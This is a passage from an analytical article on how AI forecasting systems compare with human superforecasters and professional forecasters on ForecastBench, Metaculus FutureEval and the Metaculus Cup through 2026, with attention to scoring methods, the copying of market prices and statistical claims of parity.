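| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with freeze values | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with news | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.139 |
| Dummy entry (crowd forecast or 50%) | 0.250 | 0.073 | 0.162 |

The superforecasters clearly beat every model and led on both types of question. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with freeze values, tied with the public overall, doing better on dataset questions and worse on market questions. The survey showed people the freeze values too, so it is fairer to compare them with models that also had those values. The best model without them scored 0.136. The superforecasters had the advantages of discussion and of pooling several people's forecasts, but pooling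 alone can't explain their lead, because the public's median combined far more forecasts per question.

On market questions, the superforecasters did no better than a dummy entry that repeated the crowd forecast. But many of these questions were still open, and the provisional scoring favours the crowd. Dominus later compared the two on the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026. The superforecasters scored better, with 0.083 against the crowd's 0.100, but the gap was only a little larger than chance could easily produce.

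Models, by contrast, made poor use of the crowd forecast. Seeing it improved Claude's market score from 0.133 to 0.107, but Claude would have scored much better by repeating it. The forecast Claude saw (the freeze value) was ten days older than the one the dummy entry used, but this explains little of the gap between their scores. Across 3,175 resolved questions from all rounds, Dominus found that the older crowd forecasts scored 0.084 and the newer ones 0.077.

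The same thing happened in later rounds, in which the organisers ran their own models with and without freeze values. Dominus reports these results on the Brier Index, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced in 2026. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and a constant 50% forecast gets 50. On market questions, the models' median was 51.5 without freeze values and 68.1 with them, while copying the freeze value would have scored 70.9. Some models more or less copied it. Bastani and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions and was typically within about half a percentage point of it. A good market score is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill unless it beats the score for copying the freeze value.

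### Why news did not help

Karger and colleagues also gave some models news articles, retrieved with the method from Halawi and colleagues' system. In the earlier backtest, retrieval had improved the Brier score by 0.020. Here it slightly worsened Claude's score, from 0.136 to 0.139. On the full set of 1,000 questions, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also did somewhat worse with news. Most of the harm was on dataset questions. GPT-4 Turbo's dataset score worsened from 0.172 to 0.211, while its market score barely changed.

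News unsurprisingly didn't help with dataset questions. Newspapers rarely report anything useful about next month's temperature in Abbeville or a particular chess player's rating, and irrelevant articles may distract a model from the historical pattern. But this doesn't explain why news didn't help with market questions either, even though Halawi and colleagues had used questions from much the same platforms.

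One possible reason is timing. Halawi and colleagues made forecasts at up to five dates per question, some close to the end, when the news may nearly settle the answer. ForecastBench takes one forecast, which can be years before the question closes. Leakage in the backtest is another possible reason. But search also greatly improved the AIA Forecaster's results in its small live test, where the markets closed within days. Evidently retrieval can help a lot without leakage when the outcome is near, so timing is probably at least part of the explanation. The retrieval settings may matter too, because Halawi and colleagues had tuned them for their own questions and models.

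### Pairs of events

Models did worst on combination questions, which ask about two events. To answer these well, a forecaster has to consider how the events are related. For example, whether US share prices reach a record high probably has nothing to do with whether Spain wins the World Cup, but it has a lot to do with whether the US enters a recession.

The team calculated people's answers to the combination questions by multiplying their forecasts for the two single questions, as if the events were independent. With these questions included, the superforecasters scored 0.076, the public 0.096 and the best model, GPT-4o with freeze values, 0.130.

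These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because combination questions are easier to score well on. A forecaster who gives each of the four outcomes 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875, while one who says 50% on a single question gets 0.25. That helps explain why the human scores improved, and it makes the models' results less impressive. With single questions excluded from the averages, GPT-4o scores about 0.18 on pairs of dataset questions, hardly better than giving each outcome 25%. The superforecasters' calculated forecasts score about 0.08.

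Karger and colleagues say that assuming independence put people at a disadvantage, since they might have done better by considering how the events were related. But the calculation also helped people by guaranteeing that their four probabilities obeyed the rules of probability, such as adding up to 100%, whereas the models had to produce all four themselves. A fairer test would also multiply the models' single forecasts, to show whether the models failed at the arithmetic or had worse forecasts to begin with.

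More recent systems still have trouble with coherence. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with news search on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. For each question they generated logically related ones, including its opposite, a set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and stricter or looser versions. The probabilities for these questions must be consistent. For example, a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% than by at least 1%. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately, and its answers were often inconsistent.

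Averaging ten runs of each question removed about half the inconsistency, so a large part of it was random variation. The team then trained a small model to read all the related forecasts, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise them together. This reduced the violations by 82–90% and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved less than a third as much.

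This seems to conflict with *Tetlock Among the Machines*, in which de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that AI agents "now understand probabilities add to 100%". Perhaps they do when given all the options together, but GPT-5.1 didn't reliably apply the rule across separate questions. Newer models may do better. Yuan and colleagues didn't test the joint probabilities of two different events, so their results don't show whether models have improved at ForecastBench's original combination questions.

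### What a live test costs, and a simulated alternative

Asking about the future rules out leakage, but it is slow. The ten-year forecasts from July 2024 won't resolve until 2034. FutureSearch describes the problem this creates for a developer who changes a system's prompt and wants to know whether the change helped. Finding out takes months, and by then the news, the questions and the competing systems have all changed. The developer can't go back and run the old prompt under the same conditions.

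A live test also can't show what would have happened otherwise. A model might forecast that inflation will rise if a central bank cuts interest rates. If the bank keeps rates unchanged, there is no outcome to score the forecast against.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids these problems by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. Computer players play to turn 60. The forecaster then gets a report on each civilization's history and current state, and answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as how many cities a civilization will have at turn 240. The simulation supplies the answers immediately, and researchers can give the same report to any number of models.

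Because the researchers control the game, they can also copy a saved game, change one thing and run both versions. In their pilots, they switched a civilization to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold. Models could then forecast the effects of the change and be scored against what happened in the modified game. Lee and colleagues found gains from these conditional forecasts for all nine models they compared, but they describe the experiments as demonstrations.

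The nine models' ordinary forecasts on yes/no questions had average Brier scores from 0.220 to 0.313. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so even the best model did only modestly better. The models answered questions about the current state of the game almost perfectly, so they had little trouble reading the reports. The simulation can also produce many rare outcomes quickly. In a companion analysis of forecasts at the longest horizons, the model gave each civilization's treasury only a 10% chance of ending below a certain level, but about half did.

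It is uncertain how much this reveals about forecasting real events. Models that did well in the game tended to do well on ForecastBench's dataset questions, but the correlation was only moderate (0.43 across 30 models). The computer players follow fixed rules, unlike people, who adapt to one another. A pilot with ten human participants was too small for a useful comparison.

Lee and colleagues also suggest running the same world many times with different random events. They could then compare a forecast of 60% with how often the event happened across those runs, instead of with a single yes-or-no outcome.

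## AI systems against top human forecasters in 2025 and 2026

All of ForecastBench's superforecaster scores come from its first round in July 2024, so any later comparison is between AI systems' answers to new questions and people's answers to old ones. Metaculus avoids this problem in its FutureEval tournaments, where professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions in the same season. On both ForecastBench and FutureEval, the best AI systems were well behind the human forecasters in 2025 and roughly level with them by mid-2026.

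### Adjusting for difficulty

A raw Brier score depends partly on the questions, so raw scores aren't a fair way to compare forecasters who answered different ones. Since October 2025, ForecastBench has used a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which subtracts an estimate of how hard each question was. For market questions, this estimate is the market's squared error on the day the forecasts were due.

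Suppose Dev's only forecast is an 80% chance that a government will survive a confidence vote, and Eva's only forecast is a 50% chance that a strike will end by Friday. The market probabilities are 90% and 40%, and both events happen. Dev's Brier score is 0.04 and Eva's is 0.25, so Dev looks much better. But the market scored 0.01 on Dev's question and 0.36 on Eva's. Dev did 0.03 worse than the market and Eva did 0.11 better, so Eva leads after the adjustment. ForecastBench then adds the average difficulty (here 0.185) back to both adjusted scores so that they look like ordinary Brier scores, which gives Dev 0.215 and Eva 0.075.

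Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench fits a statistical model that gives every forecaster a skill level and every question a difficulty level, choosing the values that best explain the actual scores. This works only if there is enough overlap in the questions forecasters answer. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so they can be compared only through other models, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge. If the superforecasters beat an older model by 0.03 in 2024, and a new model beats the same older model by 0.03 on later questions, the new model is rated equal to the superforecasters. This assumes the older model still forecasts as well as it did in 2024, although its training data is ageing. ForecastBench limits this problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cut-off, according to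 Dominus.

Everyone's published score changes as more questions resolve, because the average difficulty changes. On market questions, the superforecasters' Brier Index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, though their forecasts hadn't changed. The scores are mainly useful for comparing forecasters on the same date, and even those gaps shrink somewhat on the Brier Index as the average difficulty rises.

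### From a clear gap to "parity"

In October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better). The statistician Nate Silver had recently predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Linear extrapolation suggested that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

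Outside teams then began submitting their own systems. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the gap had narrowed to 0.017, with entries from xAI and Cassi AI tied for second place. The xAI team gave an early version of Grok 4.20 search tools and averaged eight forecasts. Cassi used a longer pipeline. In its last step, the system compared its forecast with the market price, and a language model could revise the forecast if the two differed a lot. This step improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01.

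Results on the two kinds of question then diverged. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Three of them had fallen back by mid-April, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the comparison, called the early result noise. But AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard by July.

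AI systems took a little longer to catch up with superforecasters on market questions. In April the superforecasters still led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index, equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059. An entry that Cassi submitted in May overtook them at the end of June. On 16 July the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute gave more weight to the market result because dataset questions reward looking up figures and past frequencies, which language models do quickly, while market questions more often need judgement about one-off events.

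### What the p-values can show

The Institute tested the assumption that each leading system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if that assumption were true. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. All are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the Institute called these systems "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters.

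A high p-value does not show that two forecasters are equally good, because even a large real gap can produce one when there are too few questions. In Dominus's figures for market questions, Cassi's system had beaten the market by 0.022 on its questions by August (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters had beaten it by 0.017 on theirs (0.002 to 0.035). Cassi was therefore 0.005 ahead, but combining the two intervals gives a margin of error of about 0.024, so Cassi could be almost 0.03 better than the superforecasters or 0.02 worse.

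In April, Good Judgment called the superforecasters' lead on market questions "commanding", but that lead was also about 0.02, probably small enough to be due to chance. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August, and entering more AI systems doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few questions.

Testing for parity would require setting a margin in advance, say 0.01, and showing that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within it. ForecastBench can't yet do this on market questions. For xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values are weak evidence against parity, since a gap that large would appear only about one time in seven if the systems were as accurate as the human forecasters. The Institute wrote that the results fit parity better than they fit AI superiority.

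### The critics

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the announcement, objected mainly that the Institute had compared improving AI systems with two-year-old data on human forecasters. The Institute had already conceded that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and had planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. No results from that round seem to have appeared by early December. On 19 November, the blogger Scott Alexander still cited the July post in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), although he had recently talked to people at the Institute.

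Good Judgment also wrote that the superforecasters had worked "largely alone". That is an overstatement, because they could discuss one another's forecasts in the second half of the survey. But Good Judgment's clients do get more than ForecastBench tested. Even a basic order includes at least 16 superforecasters per question, compared with about eight in the 2024 survey, as well as people assigned to challenge the forecast and regular updates as news arrives. ForecastBench probably understates what such a team can do. AI systems would also benefit from updating their forecasts, so it's unclear how much the gap would change.

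Good Judgment also disputes the choice of questions. It says that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, and that some market questions are effectively dataset questions. Its examples are whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The temperature example is fair, but the Messi example is weaker, because a database can show how many goals he scored without being much help in predicting them. Developers have also had two years to study ForecastBench's sources and question templates, which the superforecasters were seeing for the first time.

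Good Judgment objected that the July announcement did not mention that GPT-4.5 had mostly repeated the market's forecasts. Dominus examined this using ForecastBench's public data. Since a market question's difficulty is the market's own error, an entry that repeats the due-date price gets an adjusted score of exactly zero, and an entry must improve on that price to do better. Bastani and colleagues' description of the scoring supports this definition of difficulty, and Dominus's formula reproduces the superforecasters' published index of 75.6. By Dominus's count, 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the due-date price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests.

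So for most entries, a good market score mainly reflects how much they used the market price. But Cassi can't have caught up just by copying the freeze value, because that would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index and Cassi scored 76.6. The superforecasters had seen the freeze values too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

The age of the price could matter more. An AI system that looks up the current price instead of the ten-day-old freeze value gains about 0.008 on average, which is more than Cassi's lead. The superforecasters could also have looked up the current price, and it is not known how often either side did.

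Dominus also reports an uncorrected p-value of 0.004 for Cassi's advantage over the market, on the grounds that the Institute had singled Cassi out beforehand. But the Institute singled it out because it topped the same leaderboard. The best of several hundred entries has usually been lucky as well as good, so that p-value overstates the evidence for Cassi's advantage. The superforecasters' p-value of 0.017 doesn't have this problem, because they were in the comparison from the start.

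Good Judgment's last piece of evidence is a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning shows that it relied on market prices. In September 2025 the superforecasters beat both by staying at 100% for a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s. This evidence is weak because the Federal Reserve normally decides on rates only eight times a year, and moving from 92% to 100% on a cut that happens improves the Brier score on that question by only 0.0064.

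### FutureEval: the same questions at the same time

Good Judgment also noted that Metaculus's professional forecasters (Pros) had led the bots in every contest "by a large margin". This was soon out of date. In September, Wilson (2026) published the spring season's results in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

That season, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. Under the rules Metaculus set when the series began, it counts only forecasts made before it reveals the crowd forecast, so people usually have one to three days to answer. Bots therefore can't copy the crowd on these questions, though they might find a similar question on a prediction market.

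Metaculus combines the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another, and uses each team's median forecast on yes/no questions. It picks the bots by their results on questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions used to compare the teams.

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. On a yes/no question, it is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability). If the bots give an event 60%, the Pros give it 70% and it happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15. If it doesn't happen, the bots gave the actual outcome 40% and the Pros gave it 30%, so the score is about +29. A negative average means the Pros did better. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 57% instead of 70%.

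| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer result. This high value reflects how close the average is to zero and is a poor guide to how precisely Metaculus measured it. The implied interval is wider than the spring one and is still consistent with a modest lead for either side. The improvement since Q2 2025, however, is far too large to attribute to chance.

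The highest-scoring individual forecasters were still people. In spring, nine of the ten Pros scored more points than every bot. In summer, four Pros did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. This ranking adds up points across questions, so it penalises bots that missed some. In spring, the bot Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average than six of the ten Pros, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

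Combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots catch up with the Pro team. In spring the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots lowered the score, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The design of the bots also seems to matter more than it did. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which all use much the same prompt, and one of them won the tournament in Q1 2025. In spring 2026, for the first time, none reached the top ten.

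### The Metaculus Cup

AI systems have also entered the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions a season. Humans finished first and second in the spring 2026 Cup, and a system from the forecasting company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treated the Cup as a head-to-head match between top humans and AIs, though with so few questions luck can easily change the order. Metaculus's best simple bot came 33rd. According to *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, that put it in the top 3% of 1,130 entrants, but only 54 of them answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd in that group.

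AI did better in the summer Cup. On 20 August, with the contest still running, the top five were:

| Place | Forecaster | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | laertes (AI) | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi (AI) | 556.7 |
| 5 | manticAI (AI) | 533.0 |

de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compared such standings to "exhibition results" and warned against concluding from them that AI had become the equal of human forecasters. The fall Cup ends on Metaculus (2026)'s listed date of 1 January 2027.

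### Where the two designs disagree

Models improved fairly steadily on ForecastBench, but in FutureEval the bot team made no clear progress until mid-2025, then nearly caught up by the next comparison with the Pros, in early 2026. The intervals around the early FutureEval scores are wide enough that some progress could have gone undetected, but a steady trend doesn't fit the scores very well.

Cassi's results are harder to reconcile. On ForecastBench, its system matched the median of about eight superforecasters, which should be harder than matching one good forecaster. Yet in the spring FutureEval season, Cassi's bot finished behind all ten Pros. The bot may have been an older version, since it made those forecasts before Cassi's May entry on ForecastBench, and with 97 questions its score was uncertain. But ForecastBench also supplies market prices and bases half its score on dataset questions,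 while FutureEval withholds the crowd forecast. FutureEval is therefore the better guide to how well AI systems forecast without a crowd's help, and the best individual people were still ahead on it in summer 2026.

Both comparisons mostly cover the near future. FutureEval's questions resolve within months. ForecastBench asks about events up to ten years away, but most of the questions that have resolved so far had short horizons. ForecastBench has asked only yes/no questions, while FutureEval also includes other types, with 21 numeric and 9 multiple-choice questions in the spring comparison. The bots did better than the Pros on the numeric questions and worse on the multiple-choice ones, but there were too few questions for either result to mean much.

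Neither properly tests conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. Alexander reports that the Institute tried such questions about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, and expected performance on them to be measured better within a few months. Forecasting companies, including FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, already offer conditional forecasts as a product.

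Even an accurate conditional forecast may mislead someone making a decision. A crash might be more likely after a Democratic victory only because a weak economy had helped the Democrats win. A forecaster could allow for this by also considering the state of the economy before the election and any other factors that might affect both events. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a panel of people to forecast but feasible for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, according to Alexander, but nobody has studied how well it works.
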